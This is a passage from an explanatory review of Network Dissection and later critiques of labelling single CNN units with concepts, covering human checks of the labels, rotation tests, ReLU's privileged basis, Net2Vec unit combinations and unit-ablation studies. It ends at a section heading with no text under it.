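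Dividing by the number of units doesn't give a fair comparison either, because once the number of concepts stops growing, each added unit lowers the ratio, even if the layer still detects everything it did before. Comparing networks with layers of equal width avoids this problem. Bau and colleagues used such a set to compare ways of training without human labels, and nearly all the networks in it were versions of AlexNet.

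The released code includes a sample plotting script that picks the best concept in each category separately, so a unit that passes the cut-off for both an object and a colour counts once under each. The paper's definition allows a unit only one label. If Bau and colleagues used this script for their published charts, some of the totals are higher than they would be under that definition.

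## What the first dissections found, 2017 to 2018

An IoU above 0.04 means that a unit's mask overlaps a concept, but a person might still reject the label. Bau and colleagues therefore began by asking people whether the labels fit. They then tested whether it makes sense to label single units at all, and compared networks by counting their unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues extended the work in 2018. The results are for convolutional networks of that time, mostly versions of AlexNet.

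### Do people accept the labels?

The check used an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs, because people had already described its units by hand. For each unit, new raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a word or short phrase and 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted. They answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the regions. Phrases from people and phrases from Network Dissection appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which were which.

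The comparison covers only the 882 units, out of 1,376, whose human description other raters had confirmed.

| Convolutional layer | Units compared | Colour or texture units among them | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 55 | 82% | 37% |
| Second | 126 of 256 | 98 | 76% | 56% |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 108 | 83% | 54% |
| Fourth | 258 of 384 | 91 | 82% | 59% |
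| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 35 | 91% | 71% |

Raters rejected 29 per cent of the labels in the fifth layer but only 9 per cent of the human phrases, so Bau and colleagues seem generous in describing the two as comparable. The accepted labels cover about 138 units, or 54 per cent of the layer. In the first layer, Broden's colours and textures provided good names for only a minority of the units.

The results for the fifth layer also depend on the kind of concept. For the 114 object units, raters accepted 75 per cent of the method's labels and 90 per cent of the human ones. For the 23 texture units, the figures were 39 and 96 per cent. The method did better than people only on scenes, at 86 against 81 per cent, but with 21 scene units that is a difference of one unit. The method probably did badly on textures because Broden has only 47 texture words and applies each to a whole image. Some of the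 disagreements are about wording. For example, people labelled one fourth-layer unit "windows" and the method labelled it "chequered"; people labelled another "horizontal lines" and the method labelled it "crosswalk".

The raters saw only the 15 images that activated each unit most strongly, so the check did not cover weaker responses. Neither paper states whether the raters also judged labels that scored below 0.04.

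### The rotation test

Szegedy and colleagues had claimed that random mixtures of units are as meaningful as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues reasoned that if most directions in a layer's activation space match some concept, replacing the units with random mixtures should change which concepts the layer matches but not how many. If training has instead aligned concepts with individual units, the layer should match fewer concepts after the replacement.

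They tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. At each position in an image, the layer produces a list of 256 numbers, f(x). Bau and colleagues multiplied every such list by a random matrix Q with 256 rows and 256 columns:

r = Q f(x)

Each row of Q defines a new unit as a weighted sum of all the old ones. The matrix is orthogonal: its rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so it rotates the lists without stretching them. The squares of the 256 weights in a row add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16. To make every rotation equally likely, Bau and colleagues filled a matrix with normally distributed random numbers and then made its rows perpendicular one after another. They scored the new units against Broden in the usual way.

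A rotation loses no information. Suppose one unit has the value a and responds only to lamps, and another has the value b and responds only to wheels. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A lamp with a = 4 and b = 0 gives 2.8 and 2.8, and a wheel with a = 0 and b = 4 gives 2.8 and −2.8. The first new unit has the same value for both objects, but the two values together still distinguish them.

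The same holds for all 256 units. Multiplying by the transpose of Q, written Qᵀ, reverses the rotation. If g is the rest of the original network, a network that starts from the rotated values can apply g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), and then

g′(Q f(x)) = g(QᵀQ f(x)) = g(f(x))

The two networks give the same answer for every image, so a difference in their detectors cannot come from a difference in ability.

The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations, which moved the units only some of the way towards the random mixtures, reduced the number by less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two further AlexNets, trained on Places365 (1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene) and on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell in both networks, and fell further in the Places365 network, which had more to begin with.

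Bau (2021), a doctoral thesis, gives a breakdown for the original layer and a random rotation of it.

| Category | Concepts matched by the units | Concepts matched after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 32 | 5 |
| Texture | 25 | 10 |
| Scene | 6 | 1 |
| Part | 6 | 1 |
| Material | 2 | 1 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 18 |

These counts fall by 75 per cent rather than 80, perhaps because they come from a different random matrix. Nearly all the object concepts disappeared, while 10 of the 25 texture concepts remained. The 18 remaining concepts are also a useful baseline, because they mean that an arbitrary mixture of the same activations gets a quarter of the layer's score.

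The test also suggests why the 2013 comparison found no difference. Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit for each of five concepts with the best random mixture. For heads, the mixture's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's.

Bau and colleagues showed that the two networks are equivalent by constructing g′ by hand. Zhou and colleagues tested whether later layers could also be trained on rotated activations. They took an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3 per cent on Places365, froze everything up to its last pooling layer, and retrained the three remaining layers from new random weights. Accuracy reached 51.9 per cent with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones, as one would expect, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs and can absorb Qᵀ into its weights. Zhou and colleagues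 conclude that interpretability and accuracy are separate properties that need separate measurements.

The results are strong evidence that units are better than random directions, at least in this layer. They do not show that units are the best directions, because a random rotation is a weak comparison. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) looked for better directions by searching, without concept labels, for a rotation after which only a few directions respond at any given position. They then named the new directions with Network Dissection. On measures adapted from the count of unique detectors, these directions scored higher than the original units in the last layers of several popular networks. Training had apparently aligned concepts with units only partially.

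### Why units are special in ReLU networks

The rotation test shows that concepts tend to line up with units but doesn't explain why. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) propose that the reason lies in ReLU (rectified linear unit), the step that replaces negative values with zero, which acts on each unit separately.

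They asked which changes to the values before ReLU can be matched by a change after it. In symbols, these are the invertible matrices A for which there is another invertible matrix B with

ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x

Swapping two units qualifies, because swapping them before ReLU gives the same result as swapping them after. So does doubling a unit, because ReLU(2x) = 2 ReLU(x). Rotations generally do not. Suppose two units have the values (1, −1) for one image and (1, −2) for another. ReLU turns both pairs into (1, 0). Rotating by 45 degrees first, with the formula used for lamps and wheels, gives (0, 1.4) and (−0.7, 2.1), which ReLU turns into (0, 1.4) and (0, 2.1). No matrix B can turn (1, 0) into both of these.

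Godfrey and colleagues prove that the only matrices that qualify for ReLU are combinations of reordering and positive rescaling. These are also exactly the matrices that leave the set of unit axes in place. The axes therefore have a special mathematical role in a ReLU layer. Without ReLU or a similar function, every set of directions would be equivalent.

This is consistent with the retraining check, in which Zhou and colleagues rotated the values after ReLU, where the next layer can undo the change. Godfrey and colleagues rotated them before ReLU in a small network that sorts pictures into ten classes, then froze the layers up to that point and trained the rest further. Random rotations reduced accuracy much more than reordering and rescaling did. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) rotated successive layers of a similar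 network in this way and found that retraining could not recover the lost accuracy. Errors rose about as much as if the rotated layers had kept random, untrained weights.

If ReLU is the cause, removing it should remove the advantage of units in the rotation test. Godfrey and colleagues checked this with Network Dissection on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50, which is built from blocks that add their input to their output and then apply a ReLU to the sum. The second was a ResNet-50 they trained without this last ReLU, which still reached 76.1 per cent accuracy. The third was ConvNeXt, a 2022 design that also has no ReLU after the sum.

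In the ordinary ResNet-50, the share of interpretable units fell as the rotation increased, as it had in AlexNet. In the modified ResNet-50 it stayed about the same, and in ConvNeXt it rose. The modified ResNet-50 is the better comparison, since ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet in other ways too. But both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so there were fewer to lose. The experiment supports the explanation, but it also limits the 2017 result, because there is little reason to label units rather than other directions where no function acts on each unit separately.

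ReLU can help explain why units align with concepts, but it does not guarantee that they will. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the axes that an architecture singles out a "privileged basis" and notes that features often fail to align with them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) hypothesizes that the more interpretable units are those that tend to be active while others are silent. Brown and colleagues also found that units did not match between networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images, even when the networks were very wide.

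### Layers and architectures

In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first two convolutional layers, and objects and parts become common in the later ones. The units that people checked show the same shift. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet.

They ranked five architectures by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer:

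ResNet > DenseNet > VGG > GoogLeNet > AlexNet

The ranking only loosely supports Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that deeper networks are more interpretable. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a 2017 set of slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, lists 16 layers for VGG and 22 for GoogLeNet, yet VGG ranks higher. The 152-layer ResNet likewise ranks above the 161-layer DenseNet, a design in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers in its block. The five designs also differ in the width of their last layer, which affects the count, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from that of other differences.

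Object classes with more detectors did not have noticeably better ones. Zhou and colleagues compared the number of units for each object class with those units' average IoU in two ResNets, one trained on Places and the other on ImageNet. The correlation was 0.08, which they call weakly positive but which is practically no relationship.

### Scenes against objects

Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet's photographs of objects. Bau and colleagues rank the training sets, from most unique detectors to fewest, as Places365, Places205 and ImageNet. They attribute this to scenes containing several objects, so that detecting objects helps a network recognise the scene. This fits the earlier finding that the scene network's detectors were mostly for objects that help distinguish one scene from another.

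However, Broden may account for some of the difference. Much of its data comes from ADE20K, which suits a network trained on scenes. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, and units that distinguish them can at best share the one label "dog", which counts once. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with very specific concepts, because a unit for the leg of a wooden stool would score poorly against "chair" and might not count as a detector. Neither paper scored the two kinds of network on images and concepts drawn equally from both domains.

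### Training without human labels

Researchers can also train a network through self-supervised learning, using a task whose answers come from the data itself, such as restoring the colours of a black-and-white photograph. Bau and colleagues dissected ten such networks, all based on AlexNet, and Zhou and colleagues raised the number to twelve. The tasks included rearranging the shuffled pieces of an image, putting video frames in order, and predicting the sound that goes with a frame.

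None of these networks came close to the number of unique detectors in networks trained on ImageNet or Places. Most had many texture detectors and few object detectors. According to slides by Zhou and colleagues, the sound network had some units for objects and parts, including one for cars with an IoU of 0.063 and one for heads with 0.061. In the same slides, the network trained to add colour has a unit for banded textures at 0.13, a tree unit at 0.039 and a head unit at 0.038. The tree and head units fall just short of the cut-off, so a network counted as having few object detectors may still have weak ones.

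Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. Sounds often come from people and cars, which would explain the detectors in the sound network, and textures may be enough for adding colour. They also note that the colouring network had almost no colour detectors. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network's training inputs were all grey, so it could not have learned to detect colour even if the task required it.

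By contrast, an 18-layer ResNet had many object detectors in its last convolutional layer after Zhou and colleagues trained it from scratch, together with a language network, to caption photographs. The ResNet was not given a list of object classes, but the captions name objects, so they were still a looser form of human labels.

### Do more detectors make a network more useful?

Both papers tested whether networks with more detectors also provide better features for new tasks. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of the last convolutional layer and measured its accuracy on other datasets, which covered human actions, indoor scenes, scenes in general and objects.

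Accuracy rose with the number of unique object detectors. But the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, with the supervised ones higher on both measures, and this division may account for much of the correlation. The trend also had exceptions within the supervised group. On human actions, for example, the most accurate features came from the ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet trained on Places365. Bau and colleagues suggest that accuracy also depends on whether the detected concepts suit the new task.

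Zhou and colleagues used the same classifiers to explain single predictions. The score for a class is a sum over units,

s = Σ wₙxₙ

where xₙ is the total activation of unit n and wₙ its weight for that class. The units with the largest products wₙxₙ contribute most, and their labels serve as the explanation. For a photograph classified as "fishing", these labels were person, tree, river and water. In a photograph of gardening that the classifier took for cutting vegetables, a table unit had responded to the ground. The products describe the classifier's sum exactly, but the explanation is only as good as the labels.

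### Training conditions

To study the effect of training itself, Bau and colleagues varied one condition at a time in the AlexNet trained on Places205.

| Change | Accuracy | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| New random starting weights (three runs) | About 50.0% | Similar numbers |
| No dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalisation added | 50.5% | Far fewer unique detectors |

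Dropout switches off random units during training so the network can't rely on any one of them. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's values to a common average and spread within each batch of training images, which speeds up training. Adding batch normalisation gave the best accuracy and the fewest unique detectors, which is further evidence that one can rise as the other falls.

Bau and colleagues measured the fall, but they only conjecture that it happens because batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, which would have an effect like that of their random rotation. Later mathematical work gives some reason to doubt this. Batch normalisation treats each unit separately, and Godfrey and colleagues show that adding it to a simple ReLU network brings only extra freedom to rescale units, not to rotate them. Their result concerns changes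 that leave the network's output the same, so it does not rule out an effect on training. ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation and still lead the ranking of architectures, so any harm it does can't be decisive.

Width had a clearer effect. Zhou and colleagues trained one AlexNet with its last convolutional layer widened from 256 to 768 units, and another with every convolutional layer except the first tripled in width. The second network's accuracy was about half a percentage point above the standard network's, and all its convolutional layers had more unique detectors. Widening the last layer beyond 768 units brought little further gain, for which they offer two possible reasons. AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or more concepts may not help it recognise scenes. It is also possible that the extra units matched concepts that Broden lacks.

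Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through Places205. Full training took 300,000 steps. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that units in the last convolutional layer start as texture detectors and become object detectors later. But units did change which object they detected. Two of them detected roads before they detected cars and aeroplanes.

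### What changes when a network learns a new task

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network on new images for a new task. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one AlexNet from ImageNet to Places365 and another from Places365 to ImageNet. They compared the labels of the 256 units in each network's last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning. 139 units (54 per cent) kept their concept in the network fine-tuned to Places365, and 135 (53 per cent) did in the one fine-tuned to ImageNet.

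The units that changed often came to detect something that looked similar. A unit for white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed in the move to Places365 by what the old and new concepts had in common. The concepts were similar in shape for 47 units, texture for 31, colour for 18 and type of object for 13. The other 8 showed no clear resemblance.

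These figures suggest that fine-tuning reuses existing units, which would help explain why it is faster than training from scratch. But if two concepts have almost the same score, a unit's label can change without much change in the unit. The waterfall unit had the labels "white" and "crystalline" along the way. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many labels would have changed if they had continued training on the original images, so it is hard to tell how much of the turnover the new task caused.

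## Whether single units hold concepts: objections from 2018 on

A label such as "dog" shows that a unit's strongest responses overlap the marked dogs well above chance. It does not show that the unit encodes the concept fully, so that finding dogs requires no other units, or exclusively, so that the unit encodes nothing else. A unit that fires on half of all dogs and on no other object would encode dogs exclusively but not fully. Fong and Vedaldi distinguished these two properties in 2018 and built Net2Vec to measure how far units fall short of each.

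### A weighted sum of units

The objections began with a counting argument. A layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene, so the network must represent at least some concepts by combinations of units. For example, AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, while Broden has 1,197 concepts. But the argument holds only for concepts that the network distinguishes, and a network trained to classify objects may not need many of Broden's. The count alone can't show that any particular concept is spread over several units.

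Net2Vec tests this concept by concept. It keeps Network Dissection's threshold Tₖ for each unit k, sets the unit's activation map Aₖ to 1 above the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and learns a weight wₖ for every unit in the layer. The predicted mask for an image x is

M(x; w) = σ( Σ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

where the sum runs over the units, 1[…] stands for the ones and zeros, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A pixel belongs to the mask if its value is above ½, which happens when the weighted sum is positive. Suppose that for "dog" a muzzle unit has a weight of 2, a fur unit 1 and a grass unit −1.5. Where only fur and grass are active, the sum is −0.5 and the value 0.38, so the pixel is left out. If the muzzle unit fires too, the sum is 1.5 and the value 0.82.

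A single unit is a combination in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0, called a one-hot vector. The value is then 0.73 where the unit fires and 0.5 elsewhere, so the cut at ½ returns the unit's own mask. Because the possible combinations include every single unit, the best combination can't score below the best unit on the images used for fitting. Only a gain on new images is informative, so Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights on Broden's training images and compared combinations with single units on its validation images.

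To find the weights for a concept, they minimised

Loss = −(1/N) Σ [ α M L + (1 − α)(1 − M)(1 − L) ]

where L is 1 on the concept's pixels and 0 elsewhere, N is the number of training images, and α is 1 minus the concept's average share of the image. The loss falls when M is high on the concept and low everywhere else. For a concept that covers 5 per cent of the image, α is 0.95, so a pixel on the concept counts 19 times as much as one outside it. Fong and Vedaldi call this binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, but that loss takes logarithms of the predictions and the printed formula has none.

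Net2Vec computes both its loss and its scores only on images that contain the concept, whereas Network Dissection also counts a unit's responses in images with other labels from the same category. A combination of units for "dog" could therefore respond to every cat in photographs without dogs, and Net2Vec would not penalize it. The scores allow a fair comparison between a combination and a single unit because both are tested on the same images, but they give little information about false alarms and can't be compared with Network Dissection's IoUs from 2017.

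### How much the combinations gain

Fong and Vedaldi also trained a simpler version that uses each unit's average activation to decide whether a concept appears anywhere in the image. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit in AlexNet.

| Convolutional layer | Marking the concept's pixels | Deciding whether it is present |
|---|---|---|
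| First | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| Second | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Third | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Fourth | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| Fifth | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Combinations of units often scored two to four times as high as single units in networks trained with human labels, and five to six times as high in self-supervised ones. This difference suggests that self-supervised networks spread Broden's concepts over more units.

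Combinations of units probably mark pixels better than single units partly because their masks are larger. A single unit's mask is too small to score well on a colour, but a combination can join many small masks into a large one. Fong and Vedaldi could have separated the effect of area from the effect of combining by also fitting a threshold to each unit-concept pair.

The same problem affects their estimate of how many units a concept needs. They kept only the units with the largest weights, refitted the weights for those units, and varied how many they kept. In the fifth layer, performance at marking a concept's pixels peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Colours may need so many only because they cover so much of each image. Area doesn't matter when the task is to decide whether a concept is present. On that task, performance on scenes was close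 to its best with about 15 units, and performance on most categories levelled off by 50. This is consistent with Agrawal and colleagues' earlier finding that most object classes needed 30 to 40 units.

Combinations did worse than the best single unit mainly on rare and small concepts. Many of the rare ones had only 10 to 100 training images, too few to fit 256 weights without overfitting. The small ones covered less than 1 per cent of the image on average, which made training unstable, especially in later layers with their coarse maps. In the fifth layer, combinations were worse at detecting whether a concept was present for 133 concepts, 103 of which appeared in at most 20 training images. In such cases, a single unit's better score is weak evidence that it encodes the concept fully.

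The combinations also gave some support to the older method. For about 82 per cent of the concepts in the fifth layer, units with a higher individual IoU tended to have larger positive weights. The units that Network Dissection picks out are therefore usually among the most heavily weighted in the combination, even when they aren't sufficient on their own.

### Shared units and missed images

To test exclusivity, Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts each unit was best for. In the first layer, the 682 concepts with pixel masks averaged 10.7 per unit, but about 15 per cent of the units were best for 20 or more. Because the count only ranks units against each other, the best unit for a concept can still match it poorly.

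Unit 66 in the fifth layer matches sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi describe it as selective for the torso of a "pastoral animal". The unit may well have one coherent meaning for which Broden has no label, but Network Dissection would name it after only one of the three animals.

Fong and Vedaldi also calculated the IoU for each image separately. For "dog" and "train", the best unit scored zero on many images that contained the concept, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. These misses do lower the dataset-wide score, although Fong and Vedaldi write that it does not consider these images. But a unit that outlines a few dogs well can get the same dataset-wide score as one that covers a small piece of every dog.

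They addressed this by showing examples from the whole range of non-zero scores, not just the top. The combinations produced recognisable masks for most of the dogs and aeroplanes sampled this way, but the single units did so only towards the upper end of the range.

### Concepts as directions

The weights for a concept form a list of 256 numbers, which defines a direction in the layer's activation space. Fong and Vedaldi compared these directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions closest to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) for marking pixels, and "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) for deciding whether a dog is present.

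They could also add and subtract directions. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" gave a direction whose nearest concept was "sky", but the cosine was only 0.17. By a rough calculation, the closest of 682 random directions in a space of this size would reach about 0.2. The example is persuasive only because "sky" is the answer a person would give. The next two concepts, "patio" and "greenhouse", are less convincing.

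Representing concepts as directions is one way around the counting argument, because a layer can have separate directions for more concepts than it has units. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a direction for each of 660 objects and parts in layers of only 512 units. At most 512 directions in such a layer can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the average angle between the trained ones was 86 degrees in one network and 88 in the other, so most pairs overlapped only slightly.

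Fitted directions also have weaknesses. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021) reports that repeated training for the same concept produces different vectors, and it averages the vectors from several runs to reduce the problem. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, fitted a separate vector to each image and found that one vector per concept is often too simple. For example, a network may represent nearby and distant cars differently, or buses and trucks in overlapping ways.

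The weights can also pick up the background. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) fitted combinations to ordinary photographs, with a newer loss and without the threshold on activations. They then tested the combinations on objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto new scenes, using more than 50 concepts and seven networks. Compared with the average over all backgrounds, the IoU for boats was 38 per cent lower in front of machinery and 21 per cent higher on open land. Machinery lowered the score for nearly every concept, so part of the effect is probably that cluttered scenes are harder. But some differences depended on the concept. Indoor scenes raised the score for cats and lowered it for cows and horses. A higher IoU therefore doesn't guarantee that a combination has captured only the concept.

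### Testing the "object detectors"

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, took the word "detector" literally and asked how many members of a class a unit detects and how many false alarms it produces. They recorded 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Two of these layers are fully connected and have no activation maps, so Network Dissection can't score them.

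Their main example is unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer, which appears to detect monarch butterflies.

| Measure | Definition | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating images that belong to one class | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity | Difference between the mean activations for the class and for all other images, divided by their sum | 0.92 |
| Recall in the top 60 | Share of all the class's images that are among those 60 | 0.05 |
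| Maximum informedness | Share of the class above a threshold minus share of other images above it, at the best threshold | 0.82 |

Of the 60 images that activated the unit most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, but 72 of the dataset's 1,241 monarch images did not activate it at all. A stricter measure is the share of a class's images that activate a unit more than any image from another class does. The best unit in the three layers, another monarch unit, reached only 8 per cent.

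Gale and colleagues also report that more than 99 per cent of the images above unit 1199's best threshold were not monarchs. This mostly reflects how rare monarchs are. A threshold that passed 92 per cent of the monarchs and 10 per cent of the other images would give the reported informedness of 0.82. About 1,140 monarchs and 72,000 other images would then pass, so 98 per cent of the images that passed would be false alarms. With equal numbers of monarchs and other images, only about one in ten would be. The unit's low recall at high precision is stronger evidence against calling it a monarch detector.

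In other networks, Gale and colleagues tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from three classes of bus. They measured each unit's precision as the share of buses among the 100 images that activated it most.

| Network and training images | Bus units | Highest IoU | Precision at highest IoU | Highest precision of any bus unit |
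|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places365 | 7 | 0.15 (two units) | 0.45 and 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 17 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

Buses made up 0.3 per cent of the photographs, so a precision of 0.53 is more than 170 times chance. Some apparent errors may also be photographs that contain buses but that ImageNet files under another class. Still, the top 100 images for the highest-scoring unit in the third network included no buses, although its average activation for buses was three times that for other images. The unit seems to respond more strongly to something else, which a label based on the best IoU does not identify.

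In a separate test, volunteers saw computer-generated images designed to activate a unit strongly and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of them said yes for only 4.3 per cent of the units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. Network Dissection had labelled 19 per cent of that layer's units as object detectors, but the two figures are hard to compare, because only 59 per cent of the output units passed the volunteers' test, even though each is trained to detect one class.

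Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their evidence is strong for AlexNet but covers only one object for the other networks. They also did not test the best candidates, since Zhou and colleagues report bus and aeroplane units with an IoU above 0.25 in DenseNet and ResNet. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends partly on how selective a unit must be to count as a detector.

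### Matching and representing

Timo Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, which also calls the 0.04 cut-off too low, sets two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept. The unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the unit must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts but doubts that single units store them.

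Part of the case against single units holding concepts rests on counts from Network Dissection. Freiesleben writes that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the cut-off, that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, and that up to 37 units match "airplane". The first claim conflicts with counts by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, who found that object detectors alone made up 42 per cent of the units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on ImageNet and 38 per cent in one trained on Places.

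The claim about concepts is fairer, and the share is even lower for objects: the Places network matched 84 of the 584 object concepts in Broden, about 14 per cent. But the network may never have learned an unmatched concept, may spread it over several units, or may have no unit whose mask reaches an IoU of 0.04 because the concept covers too much of the image. Given Net2Vec's gains, many unmatched concepts are probably spread over several units. The 37 aeroplane units are evidence that no single unit fully encodes aeroplanes, though they may also specialise, as the scene network's six lamp units did in different types of lamp.

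### How far the original aim answers the critics

Bau and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2017. They expected a network to spread some concepts over several units, and they cited earlier work that had found this. They scored units one at a time because they wanted to measure how far a layer separates concepts into single units. A low score for a concept is therefore a finding about the layer and does not count against the method.

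This answers the counting argument and the quarter of concepts matched well, since neither contradicts Bau and colleagues' claims. It also answers most of Net2Vec's main result, because a trained combination of units can beat the best single unit even though, as the rotation test had shown, single units do far better than random directions.

Defining a "detector" as any unit with an IoU above 0.04 is a weaker answer to Gale and colleagues. Under that definition, their tests set a standard that Network Dissection never claimed to meet. But Zhou and colleagues also used the labels to explain individual predictions, which requires a label to describe what the unit responded to in that particular image. If unit 66 were labelled "sheep" and contributed to a decision about a photograph of a horse, the explanation would include sheep.

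Bau and colleagues scored each unit against every concept but kept only the top label, so readers couldn't tell whether a unit also matched other concepts. Their stated aim doesn't justify this omission, because they could have published the other scores with no extra work and shown which units were shared between concepts. Later researchers addressed this by describing polysemantic units with logical formulas.

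Network Dissection (2017) only observes activations, so it cannot test Freiesleben's condition about a unit's role in predictions. Testing that condition requires switching units off and measuring what the network can no longer do.

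## Segmentation networks and tests by removing units, 2018 to 2020

A high IoU means that a unit's activity correlates with a concept, but the network may not use that unit. If the later layers gave almost no weight to a unit that responds to beds, the label "bed" would be correct but would not help explain how the network recognises bedrooms. Researchers can test whether the network uses a unit by ablating it, which means setting its output to zero. Two groups tried this in 2018 and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

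### The dispute over selective units

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues asked whether a network depends most on the units that are easiest to interpret. They scored each unit with the class selectivity index that Gale and colleagues later used. The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class.

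They then removed units one at a time from three networks and measured how much worse each network did on test images. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the drop in performance was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network that classifies small images into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to reduce performance less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective units were again no more important than others. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, wrote that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones. The paper warned that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading.

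Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment with AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, but measured the loss of accuracy for each class separately. One unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes responds to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

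Both results can hold because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points. In the three AlexNet layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. They also confirmed the earlier finding that removing selective units lowers overall accuracy less than removing other units does, although it lowers accuracy more on the worst-affected class.

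Taking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage from removing a unit, because some class will do worse by chance whichever unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing a unit with removing a random direction. To remove a direction, they rotated the layer's activations, set one rotated value to zero, and rotated back. Removing a unit hurt the worst-affected class more, so chance does not explain the whole effect.

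They also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

A unit can match a concept without being selective for a class. A good snow detector, for example, may have low selectivity for any one kind of scene because snow appears in several. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features such as snow. Zhou and colleagues compared the damage from ablating units with the units' IoU scores from Network Dissection. Ablating a unit with a higher best IoU tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class, although the relationship was weaker than for class selectivity. They suggested that units matched to concepts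 spread their contribution over many classes.

A further test used a simple classifier to predict which scene class would lose the most accuracy if a unit were removed, based on the unit's IoU scores for all the Broden concepts. The classifier was trained on units from three AlexNets and predicted the right class for 38.7 per cent of the units in two others. With 365 possible classes, this is good evidence that the scores carry information about what units do. However, the classifier used every score, not just the single label that Network Dissection normally reports.

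### Masks from a segmentation network

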